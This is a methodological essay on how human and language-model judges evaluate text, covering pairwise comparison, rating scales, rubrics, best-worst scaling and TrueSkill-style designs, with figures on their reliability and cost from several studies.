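| Method for the image descriptions | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a slider | 0.56 | 0.64 |
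| Rating with a slider | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Rating with a slider, same people again | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Rating on seven points | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Comparison was well ahead of the first round of slider ratings for adequacy, the only result available in 2010. It was barely ahead of the second round or of the seven-point scale. (Belz and Kow don't state whether they ranked systems or pairs of systems to get W for the comparisons, so small gaps mean little.)

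They were right that the slider didn't bring the improvement, and their later study supports this because it found lines and points about equal. The case for comparison itself is weaker because it rests mainly on clarity, and the image result may be due more to one poor round of ratings than to any real advantage.

### Legal work of known quality

None of these experiments could show which method was more accurate. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by using texts created with a known order of quality.

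The researchers took 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a court filing or explaining a contract's expiry terms, from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. For each task, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in qualities such as analytical depth, precision and nuance. They generated 50 answers at each level so that one unusually good or bad answer would have little effect on the results.

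Fifty-one practising lawyers judged the answers. On one task a lawyer compared the three answers in pairs, and on the next they scored each answer with a rubric. Unlike a Likert-type scale, a rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for a letter ending a contract might give two points for citing the right clause and one for stating the notice period, and deduct one for an invented court case. The lawyer adds up the points and doesn't have to rate the letter overall.

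| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that favoured the better level | 66.9% | 54.2% |

The two rows give very different impressions of the same data. A single comparison was right about two times in three, but the rank correlation is very high because the researchers pooled the judgements of about 17 lawyers for each task before working out the order. If 17 people vote and each has a 67% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54% chance. Pooling therefore turns a modest advantage per judgement into a much larger one per task. Both figures matter when choosing a method, but the second row is a better guide to how much comparing improves a lawyer's individual judgements.

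The rubrics did badly partly because they often didn't distinguish the levels of answer the researchers had set up. On single criteria, Yang and colleagues found that answers from two different levels got the same points in about three quarters of cases. For example, an intermediate answer and an excellent one may both cite the right clause, and the rubric then gives the excellent one no extra points for better reasoning. Different rubrics might have done better.

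The choice of levels may also have favoured comparison slightly, because the researchers used pairwise comparisons to check that the levels differed. Any difference found that way is, almost by definition, one that pairwise judgements can detect. GPT-5.4 made the comparisons and preferred "excellent" answers to "good" ones in 69 of 100 cases. An experienced lawyer also reviewed the approach.

The study's main limitation is that no lawyer gave an answer a single overall score, say from 1 to 7. An overall comparison beat a detailed checklist, but this could be because it was a comparison or because it was an overall judgement.

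### How much of the advantage was length?

Better answers were also longer, so always choosing the longer one would have identified the better level in 99.3% of the comparisons.

Yang and colleagues ran a follow-up with 12 of the lawyers. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same amount. Over 300 comparisons, the share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

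A simple model splits the original advantage into two parts:

- before = 50% + quality + length
- after = 50% + quality − length

Half the drop, 13.3 points, is attributed to length. This is about 66% of the original 20.3 points above chance, and everything else accounts for the remaining 7.0 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 44% to 94%.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal answer may cover an exception that the shorter one misses, and the rewritten answers may have improved in more than length. The original data also don't fit a strong preference for length, which should have made the pairs with the largest gaps in length the easiest to judge. Lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

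Still, the model's estimated win rate for answers of equal length is 57%. The rubric's 54.2% comes from a different mix of pairs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but it is quite possible that comparisons would keep only a small lead over the rubric if the levels didn't differ in length.

Length doesn't always affect which response people prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an earlier study of short chatbot responses, found that preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words.

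### When ratings and choices contradict each other

Bansal and colleagues examined whether ratings agree with direct comparisons. If a person gives one response a 5 and another a 4, they ought to prefer the first when they see the two together. Crowdworkers rated responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Other crowdworkers compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as a third option.

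Bansal and colleagues report that the two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs. Their detailed results for 500 pairs are less dramatic:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| Each favoured a different response | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie. Ties reflect a difference in precision more than a contradiction, because two responses can get the same rating on a seven-point scale even though a person who sees them together prefers one. But where both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in a large share of cases, about a third.

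The way they collected the data explains some of this. Thirteen people did the ratings and another thirteen did the comparisons, so a reversal may only mean that the two groups had different tastes. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one worker's choice matched the majority of three others who used the same method, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2, or 63.1%.

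So ratings matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's. The test isn't quite fair, because the table describes groups of three, which should agree better than a single worker and a group. The method probably made some difference, but the 60% figure mostly reflects how much people disagree about responses of similar quality.

The choice of method can also affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of Alpaca. Each generated 64 responses and kept the one to which its scoring model gave the highest score. One scoring model was trained on GPT-3.5's ratings and the other on its comparisons. People then judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model.

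| Gain in win rate over plain Alpaca | When people compared | When people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Version that learned from comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Version that learned from ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

The version that had learned from comparisons did much better when people compared responses, but the two versions were level when people rated responses. With 553 instructions, the gap of about six points in the first column is only just larger than chance would produce. The finding is therefore tentative, but it is a reason to check results with both methods.

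### Translations side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* by having the same three professional translators judge each text in three ways. The translators marked every error in one translation at a time, marked every error in two translations side by side, or simply chose the better of two translations, with "about the same" as an option. A formula turned the marked errors into scores.

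| | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Significant differences between systems | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Song and colleagues emphasise that agreement was higher with two translations, but the only large gain came from marking errors side by side in German. Simply choosing between the two raised agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02. The order of the systems differed for only one of the ten pairs, and that difference was not significant.

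Seeing two translations together helped much more with consistency. If two systems make the same mistake, a translator should mark it in both. When translators saw one translation at a time, they marked such errors in the same place 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw the two together, they did so 68% and 79% of the time.

Some of this gain has another cause. The translators did the single-translation work in 2023 and the rest in 2024. Consistency also rose for pairs of systems that they never saw together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Comparing may have made them more alert in general, as Song and colleagues suggest, or their habits may have changed in a year. If the rise for those pairs reflects every cause except the display, about half of the total gain comes from having the two translations on one screen.

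This is the most convincing reason to show texts together, and it doesn't require giving up scores. WMT's contrastive method follows the same logic.

### Attractive surfaces

Comparing two texts side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them, which may not be what the researcher wants to measure. For example, BlenderBot's longer responses did much better in side-by-side tests than in ordinary conversations. The most systematic evidence concerns language models used as judges.

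Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot responses, noted which one a judge model preferred, and had another model rewrite the rejected one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. When the judge compared the two again, it changed its preference in about 35% of cases, but when it scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the order changed in only 9%.

An insensitive method could also resist such tricks, so the 9% alone doesn't prove that separate scores were more accurate. A further test by Tripathi and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They made responses to instructions about format, such as "use exactly three paragraphs", and checked by program whether each one obeyed. When two responses both obeyed every instruction, the right answer was a tie. The models gave such pairs equal separate scores in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model,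 but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When the researchers made a response that broke an instruction sound more confident, the models often chose it over the correct one in direct comparisons, but their separate scores still put the correct one ahead about as often as before.

But comparison isn't always worse for model judges. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on two collections of response pairs with known human preferences. One collection contained ordinary responses, while each pair in the other included a response that looked good but didn't do what the user had asked.

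| Agreement with people | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary responses | 52.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o, deceptive responses | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary responses | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5, deceptive responses | 52.4% | 36.1% |

For ordinary responses, comparison was clearly more accurate than separate scoring for these two models. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, because whole-number scores are often equal even when people preferred one response. For deceptive responses, separate scoring was much more accurate for the weaker model but only slightly more accurate for the stronger one. All of these judges are old by 2026 standards, and the pattern suggests that comparison's disadvantage on deceptive responses shrinks as models improve.

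Jeong and colleagues also read the model's explanations for 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the weaker response and then chosen it anyway. When GPT-3.5 assessed each response alone before comparing the two, its score on the deceptive pairs rose from 36% to 54%.

Nobody has run these tests in the same form on people, so we can't assume the 35% applies to human raters. But the remedy is easy to apply, and some researchers already use it with people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts read three long research reports one by one before ranking them.

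### What ratings offer in return

Recent studies of images also found that raters agree more when they compare items than when they score them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it remained higher for comparisons when the number of judgements was equal. In a small study with eight raters, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found higher agreement for comparisons of image captions.

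Even where comparisons are more reliable, an overall preference doesn't show why a reader chose one text over another. A reader may prefer one research report to another because it covers more ground, although its citations are worse, and the developer can't tell from that choice that the citations need work. Hwang and colleagues used both approaches to check an automatic benchmark for such reports. They conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking whole systems, but that checking a particular quality requires asking experts about that quality.

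Raters can compare texts on one criterion at a time, as they did for Belz and Kow. Comparing the citations in two reports, for example, shows which report has the better ones, but not whether either report's citations are good enough to rely on.

Bradley-Terry strengths, like best-worst scores, are relative. If a developer improves all three chatbots equally, their strengths stay at 0.69, 0 and −0.69. Ratings, however, can show the improvement, as long as the raters' standards haven't changed.

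A study can also combine comparisons with ratings. Zhao and colleagues ordered the paintings mainly by the comparisons, then used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on most as fixed points on the scale from 1 to 5. A team evaluating chatbot responses could similarly have raters compare all the responses but score only a few dozen, chosen to range from very poor to very good.

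## What does each method cost in judgements, reading time and money?

A less reliable method can still be the better choice if it is cheaper, because a team can spend the savings on more raters. But papers on rating methods usually report the number of judgements, and a judgement can be anything from scoring one word to picking the best and worst of four paragraphs. A fair comparison also has to include the number of texts raters read and the minutes they are paid for.

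### One budget for 100 texts

Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that three best-worst judgements per item gave the same reliability as ten ratings per item. For 100 items, that works out as follows:

| | Rating | Best-worst scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1,000 | 300 |
| Texts in each judgement | 1 | 4 |
| Texts read in total | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Best-worst scaling needs 70% fewer judgements but 20% more reading, so the cheaper method depends on how long the texts are. Suppose that after reading, a rater takes 4 seconds to choose a rating and 8 seconds to pick the best and worst of four. If each text takes r seconds to read, the total times in seconds are:

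- rating: 1,000 × (r + 4)
- best-worst scaling: 300 × (4r + 8)

The two are equal when r is 8 seconds, which is enough time to read about 30 words. The table gives the hours for four lengths of text and the cost at $15 an hour.

| Text | Reading time | Rating | Best-worst scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 1 second | 1.4 hours, $21 | 1.0 hours, $15 |
| A sentence or two | 8 seconds | 3.3 hours, $50 | 3.3 hours, $50 |
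| A chatbot response of 120 words | 30 seconds | 9.4 hours, $142 | 10.7 hours, $160 |
| A page of 480 words | 2 minutes | 34.4 hours, $517 | 40.7 hours, $610 |

The decision times and the wage are invented, but other plausible values would give the same pattern. For single words, most of the cost comes from the time raters spend deciding, and best-worst scaling requires far fewer decisions. Nearly all of the cost comes from reading time when each item is a page of text. The calculation leaves out any rereading that raters may need to do before choosing between four long texts.

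The bigger uncertainty is whether three best-worst judgements per item can replace ten ratings for long responses, since that ratio comes from data on words and short phrases. If two judgements per item were enough, raters would read only 800 texts and best-worst scaling would be cheaper at every length. If four were needed, they would read 1,600.

Raters often have to read something else first, such as a news article before its summaries. If they judge 300 tuples, each with four summaries of the same article, they read an article 300 times. If they rate the summaries one at a time, they read an article 1,000 times, but showing four summaries under one article on each rating page reduces this to 250. A team can therefore reduce reading with either method by showing the summaries together.

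### How long raters actually take

In Santhanam and Shaikh's dialogue experiment, ranking took almost as long (32.5 minutes) as Likert-type rating (33 minutes). Magnitude estimation took about 43 minutes, perhaps because workers also had to read a human reply and think of a number.

Magnitude estimation takes each worker longer, but it could still need fewer total hours of work for a given reliability. On the Likert-type scale, 40 workers spent 33 minutes each, or 22 hours in total, and their readability ratings had a consistency of 0.75. By the Spearman-Brown formula, seven workers using magnitude estimation with the reference fixed at 100 would reach the same consistency in a total of 5 hours. For coherence, 17 workers would match the Likert-type panel in about 12 hours. These estimates assume that the higher consistency reflects better judgement, which is doubtful because the fixed reference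 may have raised agreement in other ways.

Greater sensitivity can require much more rating time. At the median times that Finch and colleagues report, rating each of their 400 chatbot conversations once as a whole takes about 19 hours, and whole-conversation ratings revealed 18 significant differences. Rating every response takes about 133 hours and revealed 26, so the eight extra differences required about 114 more hours. Their 192 pairwise comparisons took about 14 hours and revealed six.

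Collecting the conversations can take longer than judging them. In *Spot The Bot* (2020), a method for ranking chatbots from conversations they hold with each other, a judgement took about 25 seconds. A PersonaChat conversation between an expert and a bot took almost four minutes. At those speeds, 100 conversations take nearly seven hours to collect and 42 minutes to judge. *Spot The Bot* also reports that ACUTE-Eval needed close to 30 minutes to reach a significant result, but that is the total for many judgements, so it can't be compared with the 25 seconds.

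Two studies timed direct comparisons against scores. In one, Minni and colleagues had eight people judge image captions. A rating took about 10 seconds, and comparisons were not significantly faster. They argue that the decision itself must be quicker in a comparison, since comparing involves about twice as much reading. That is plausible, but raters have to be paid for their reading time as well.

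In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric score. Comparisons also recovered the intended order of quality better. Part of the time gap comes from the design. Each lawyer compared the same three answers in all three possible pairs, so they had already seen both answers by the last comparison, whereas each rubric score required them to read a new answer and work through a list of criteria. Yang and colleagues also warn that lawyers may have saved time through shortcuts, such as preferring the longer answer. At 240 words a minute, a lawyer can read about 460 words in 1.92 minutes, which isn't much for two pieces of legal work.

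These minutes are expensive when experts do the judging. Yang and colleagues valued the work of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125. At the lower rate, a comparison costs $4 and a rubric score nearly $10. At the higher rate, they cost $32 and $79. The whole study took 242 hours, worth $48,500, though much of the work was pro bono. Those totals imply that the large-firm lawyers worked only about 21 of the hours but accounted for more than 40% of the value. These figures exclude the time experts spend writing the rubrics.

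### Is best-worst scaling 4.5 times slower?

Han and colleagues describe best-worst scaling as taking about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. The figure comes from *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), which studied biased remarks in messages praising a colleague, such as "You're a great engineer for a woman!" Four trained linguists put each sentence into one or more categories of bias. They then used best-worst scaling to judge how strong the bias was in the 107 sentences that at least one of them had marked.

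The linguists spent an average of 25 seconds on each sentence when choosing categories. With best-worst scaling, they reported spending about 60 seconds on each tuple of four sentences, less than the 100 seconds they would have needed to categorise four sentences separately.

The rest of the 4.5 comes from repetition. Each linguist needed about 45 minutes to categorise the 107 sentences once and about 3.5 hours for best-worst scaling. At a minute per tuple, 3.5 hours is enough for 210 four-sentence tuples, so each linguist saw every sentence about eight times rather than once. The outputs also differed, since categorisation gave each sentence a category and best-worst scaling gave it a score for strength.

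At the linguists' speeds, the result for the 100-item budget reverses. A thousand single judgements at 25 seconds each take 6.9 hours, and 300 tuples at 60 seconds each take 5 hours. The 4.5 figure is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when a team replaces one quick label per rater with a full best-worst design, but it doesn't show that best-worst scaling is slower for the same reliability.

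Glenn and colleagues make two other points about cost that are easier to accept. In a larger collection of 4,224 sentences, only 452 contained any bias, so most tuples would consist largely of sentences with no bias to compare. And because best-worst scores are relative, a company with a new batch of messages has to build new tuples that mix old and new messages, whereas with ratings it can rate the new batch alone.

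As a cheaper substitute, they suggest counting how many of the four linguists marked a sentence as biased at all. This count correlated with the best-worst scores at 0.72, but it has only a few possible values, so it can't order the sentences that all four marked.

### Sorting reviews with iterated best-worst scaling

Han and colleagues wanted to rank thousands of product reviews from most negative to most positive. They developed iterated best-worst scaling, which borrows its idea from Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list by computer. It works like this:

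1. Draw four reviews at random and have a rater pick the most positive and the most negative. These two become the markers.
2. Show the two markers with two new reviews, and have a rater pick the most positive and the most negative of the four.
3. Put a new review in the upper group if it is more positive than the upper marker, in the lower group if it is more negative than the lower marker, and otherwise in the middle group.
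4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every review is in a group.
5. Start again from step 1 inside each of the three groups.

Three rounds give up to 27 ordered groups, and four rounds give up to 81.

Suppose the markers are "Works perfectly" and "Broke after a day", and the new reviews are "Best thing I ever bought" and "Does the job". The rater picks "Best thing I ever bought" as most positive and "Broke after a day" as most negative. "Best thing I ever bought" goes into the upper group. "Does the job" should go into the middle, but the two picks don't show whether it is less positive than "Works perfectly". Two picks from four items always leave one of the six pairs without an order, so this step needs an extra comparison.

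Each tuple places two new reviews, so 100 reviews take 49 tuples in the first round and roughly 140 over three rounds. That means reading about 560 texts, compared with 100 if one person rates each review once. Han and colleagues use a simpler estimate, in which k rounds cost k times as much as one.

The 27 groups are also very unequal in size. The best and worst of four random reviews fall on average at the 80th and 20th percentiles of the collection, which leaves about 60% of the reviews between them. After three rounds, the group placed in the middle every time holds about 0.6³, or 22%, of all the reviews, while the top group holds less than 1%. Much of the effort therefore goes to the extremes, and the method separates ordinary reviews rather poorly.

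Errors are also a problem, because only one worker judged each tuple and a review placed in the wrong third in the first round can't move to another third later. In ordinary best-worst scaling, one bad pick changes an item's score a little, and other tuples can make up for it.

### Can a plain slider replace it?

Han and colleagues looked for a cheaper method by testing three ways of rating 100 reviews directly, collecting ten ratings per review with each. Workers chose one of seven labelled points, moved a slider, or clicked anywhere on a blank line. Unlike a slider, the blank line has no starting position that could influence the answer. Each format also had a version with separate questions for positive and negative feelings.

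| Format | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of ten | Correlation with the reviewers' star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven points | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.881 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.881 |
| Click on a line | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.877 |
| Seven points, two questions | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.828 |
| Slider, two questions | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.872 |
| Click on a line, two questions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.879 |

The slider and the seven-point scale were equally reliable. Clicking on a line was less reliable with one rater, but the average of ten ratings matched the star ratings almost as well as the other two methods did. Workers were fastest with the single-question slider. Splitting the question in two took longer in every version and brought no benefit here.

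When Han and colleagues took one rating per review, the slider's scores also matched the iterated best-worst ranking more closely than the other formats' scores did. They conclude that researchers can "comfortably rely" on direct scores, which they call more efficient and "similarly robust".

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since one quick rating per review is cheaper than three rounds of tuples. The evidence for "similarly robust" is weaker. Han and colleagues judged the slider against the iterated ranking, which is a weak standard because only one worker judged each tuple. The star ratings are a better check because they come from the people who wrote the reviews. Han and colleagues show that average stars rise from the lowest groups to the highest, but give no overall correlation to compare with the slider's 0.881. They also didn't time best-worst scaling, relying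 instead on the figure of 4.5.

The dialogue test is a stronger reason for caution. Workers used the slider to judge 40 responses to each of 200 short conversations, 8,000 in all. For each conversation, people had written nine of the responses and various chatbots had written the rest. Three workers judged each of 2,000 responses, and their scores correlated at only about 0.3.

If we treat the 0.3 as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 21 ratings per response for an average with a reliability of 0.9. Four would be enough for the product reviews. Han and colleagues collected one rating each for most of the dialogue responses.

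The slider may not have caused the low agreement, because people disagree more about what makes a good reply than about whether a review is positive. But nobody judged these responses with best-worst scaling, so the study can't show that a slider is an adequate substitute for it when evaluating dialogue. For short reviews, a slider or a seven-point scale is probably an adequate substitute.

To save more money, Han and colleagues also trained a small language model on the slider scores and used it to rank the remaining reviews. With 500 training annotations, its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the iterated ranking, and with 4,000 it reached 0.73, so most of the benefit came from the first few hundred. On dialogue, the correlation was only about 0.3. Han and colleagues describe this as approaching human performance because the workers agreed no better with each other, but such weak agreement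 is a low standard to match.

### Why comparing every pair gets expensive

With k systems there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Suppose a team wants 100 ratings for each system, or 100 comparisons for each pair:

| Systems | Ratings | Pairs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 6 | 600 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 45 | 4,500 |
| 28 | 2,800 | 378 | 37,800 |

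The lawyers' speed advantage with pairwise comparison would disappear the same way as the number of answers grows. Comparing every pair at 1.92 minutes each takes less time than scoring every answer at 4.73 minutes each only when there are five answers or fewer. With ten answers, the 45 comparisons would take 86 minutes and the ten rubric scores would take 47.

The Bradley-Terry model lets teams leave out some pairs, and they can reduce the number of comparisons further by choosing the remaining pairs well. If chatbot A has beaten chatbot C 19 times out of 20, a 21st comparison will add little evidence about which is better.

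### TrueSkill

TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players on Microsoft's Xbox, applies this idea. It updates each system's estimated skill much as Elo does, but it also keeps an uncertainty σ for each system. The estimate changes more when σ is large, and σ shrinks with every comparison (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018, *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*).

To decide which systems should meet next, the software computes a match quality for each pair:

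match quality = √(2γ²/c²) × e^(−(difference in skill)² / (2c²)), where c² = 2γ² + σ₁² + σ₂²

Here γ is a constant that sets how big a difference in skill must be to count as large. If three chatbots have skills of 2.0, 1.8 and 0, and γ and every σ are 0.5, then c is 1.

| Pair | Difference in skill | Match quality |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| B and C | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 0.10 |

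If the software draws A's next opponent in proportion to match quality, it picks B 88% of the time. This favours close matches, which give more information. If A beats C as expected, A's skill rises by only 0.01 (ignoring ties). C's skill would rise by 0.59 if it beat A, but that is unlikely.

WMT used TrueSkill to rank translation systems in the mid-2010s, before it turned to direct assessment.

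### EASL

Sakaguchi and Van Durme's own method, EASL (Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels), combines this way of choosing items with ordinary scores. Raters see five items together and score each from 0 to 100. In every round, the software selects the items whose scores are least certain and groups each one with four others that have similar scores so far.

The software stores two numbers for each item, α and β, which both start at 1. It converts each rating to a score s between 0 and 1, then adds s to α and 1 − s to β. The item's final score is (α − 1) / (α + β − 2). If three raters give an item 80, 90 and 70, α becomes 3.4 and β becomes 1.6, so the final score is 2.4 / 3, or 0.8.

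That is the average of the three scores, and with these starting values the result is always the average. Any advantage over plain ratings must therefore come from which items raters see and from seeing them side by side. Two scores of 0 and 100 leave an item with the same α and β as two scores of 50, so the software calculates the same uncertainty for both items and doesn't prioritise the first, even though its raters disagree.

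Sakaguchi and Van Durme tested EASL by having people rate how common 150 English verbs are, then checking the results against counts from a large collection of texts. Two rounds of EASL came close to the accuracy of three separate ratings per verb. When people rated the political leaning of 150 short statements, four rounds were as accurate as six separate ratings per statement. In both cases EASL saved about a third of the ratings, which would let a team cover 50% more items for the same money. It also needed fewer ratings to rank ten German-to-English translation systems.

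The experiments don't separate the effect of how items were chosen from the effect of showing several at once, since raters using the ordinary method saw one item at a time. Showing five random items together might have produced some of the saving.

EASL had a clear advantage over a version that used only comparisons in scoring the statement "democrats are corrupt", whose target score was 0 on a scale from very conservative to very liberal. The statement scored 7.4 with EASL and 7.1 with plain ratings, but 29.9 with comparisons alone, because comparisons show which statement is further to one side, not how close it is to the end of the scale.

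The workers earned one cent per item. Sakaguchi and Van Durme put this at $8 an hour, assuming five seconds per item, but at that speed it comes to $7.20. At ten seconds per item, it would be $3.60. A rate per judgement that seems fair for verbs would be very low for chatbot responses, which take longer to read.

### Looking only for the winner

Developers often need to know only which system is best, not how all the systems rank. Mohankumar and Khapra (2022), in *Active Evaluation*, tested 13 algorithms that use earlier results to choose each new pair, so that raters spend little time on systems that are clearly losing. They replayed human judgements from 13 datasets and recorded how many comparisons each algorithm needed to identify the best system in at least 190 of 200 runs. The best algorithm, RMED, needed 80% fewer comparisons on average than choosing pairs uniformly at random.

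| Texts | Systems | Every pair equally | RMED | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, Finnish to English | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 | 40% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 11 | 5,893 | 1,162 | 80% |
| Translations, Turkish to English | 9 | 19,479 | 2,028 | 90% |
| Restaurant descriptions | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 | 94% |
| Paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 97% |

On subsets of the paraphrase systems, the number of comparisons grew with the square of the number of systems when every pair was equally likely to be chosen, but only linearly with RMED. The 825,211 comparisons are more than five times the number of human judgements in that dataset, so the simulation must have reused some judgements.

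The number of comparisons needed depends on how close the best systems are, as well as on how many systems there are. Finding the best of nine Turkish systems took far more comparisons than finding the best of 14 Finnish ones, probably because the top Turkish systems were closer in quality. To be about 95% sure of naming the better of two systems, a team needs around 70 comparisons if people prefer the better system's output 60% of the time, 270 if they prefer it 55% of the time, and 6,800 if they prefer it 51% of the time. Choosing pairs well avoids wasting comparisons on unequal systems, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to separate the last two.

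Mohankumar and Khapra then added an automatic measure of text quality to predict the results of comparisons, so that people judged only the uncertain cases. They also used it to drop weak systems before anyone judged them. This cut the remaining human judgements by 89% on average, to a few hundred or fewer. For the restaurant descriptions, the number fell from 3,753 to 40.

With 40 human judgements for 16 systems, the result depends mostly on the automatic measure, which predicted only 54% of individual choices correctly on those texts. The measure can still find the best system if its errors cancel out over many texts, but not if it consistently scores a worse system higher. On summaries, every measure did worse than guessing, so Mohankumar and Khapra left summaries out of this test. They recommend that teams first check the measure against some human judgements of their own texts, and not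 use it if it predicts those judgements poorly.

None of the 13 datasets contained dialogue. A team that also wants to know which system came second, or how far behind it was, will need more comparisons than the numbers given here.

### Ranking ten texts at a time

Raters provide more comparisons per text read when they order more texts at once. A single pair yields one comparison from two texts, or 0.5 per text. Picking the best and worst of four texts yields five comparisons, or 1.25 per text. Fully ranking ten texts yields 45, or 4.5 per text.

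Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated ways to reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank 1,000 texts by bias. Comparing every pair once would take 499,500 comparisons. Their baseline used 12,000, pairing each text with one other in each of 24 rounds. The best alternative used three rounds of lists of ten, or 300 lists. They counted each list as five comparisons because it has five times as much text as a pair, which makes the total equivalent to 1,500 comparisons.

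| | Pairs | Lists of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, in comparisons | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| Texts read | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons obtained | 12,000 | 13,500 |
| Rank correlation with the true order | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Ranking lists of ten texts instead of comparing pairs cut the cost by seven eighths with no loss of accuracy. Similar accuracy is to be expected, because the lists supplied slightly more comparisons than the pairs did. The saving depends on someone being able to order ten texts with no more effort than it takes to read them. Haak and Schaer consider their cost measure a reasonable estimate for human raters too, but they did not test any human raters. A person ranking ten chatbot responses would have to keep going back to earlier ones, and would probably make more mistakes in the middle of the list.

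When the language model GPT-5-nano judged which of 3,673 news sentences were biased, its accuracy was 78.4% with lists and 79.6% with pairs, so the cheaper lists were only slightly less accurate. The larger GPT-5-mini reached 80.3% with lists and 78.0% when it assessed each sentence on its own. On a second dataset, which measured bias on a continuous scale, GPT-5-mini's separate scores matched the human labels slightly better than its lists did, with correlations of 0.542 and 0.537. For these judges, assessing each text on its own was nearly as accurate as using lists, the most economical form of comparison, and it required reading each text once instead of three times.

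## Can the scores be averaged, and what conclusions does each scale allow?

If one chatbot averages 4.2 out of 5 and another averages 4.0, most papers conclude that the first is better. Comparing averages treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the raters only said that a 5 is better than a 4 and a 4 is better than a 3. This assumption is often harmless, but it can change which system ranks first.

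### Four levels of measurement

S. S. Stevens, who developed magnitude estimation, also divided measurements into four levels and set rules for which statistics suit each one. Williams (2021) discusses these rules in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*.

| Level | What the numbers show | Example | A statement they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | category only | type of error | "Most errors were omissions." |
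| Ordinal | order | poor, fair, good | "The middle response was fair." |
| Interval | order and equal steps | temperature in Celsius | "Today is 5 degrees above average." |
| Ratio | equal steps and a true zero | reading time | "This text took twice as long." |

The points of a Likert-type scale are ordinal unless there is reason to think that raters treat the steps as equal. Either way, they don't support ratios. If five points are numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the rater's task stays the same, but ratings of 4 and 2 become 3 and 1, so "twice as good" becomes "three times as good".

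### How two systems can swap places

Suppose a rater scores five responses from each of two systems. System A gets five 4s, and system B gets three 5s and two 3s.

| Where the five points lie | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4.6, 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

If the steps between ratings are equal, B wins. But the rater may think that a 3 has a real flaw and that a 4 is nearly as good as a 5. The second row describes that rater better, and A wins in that row even though the ratings are the same in both.

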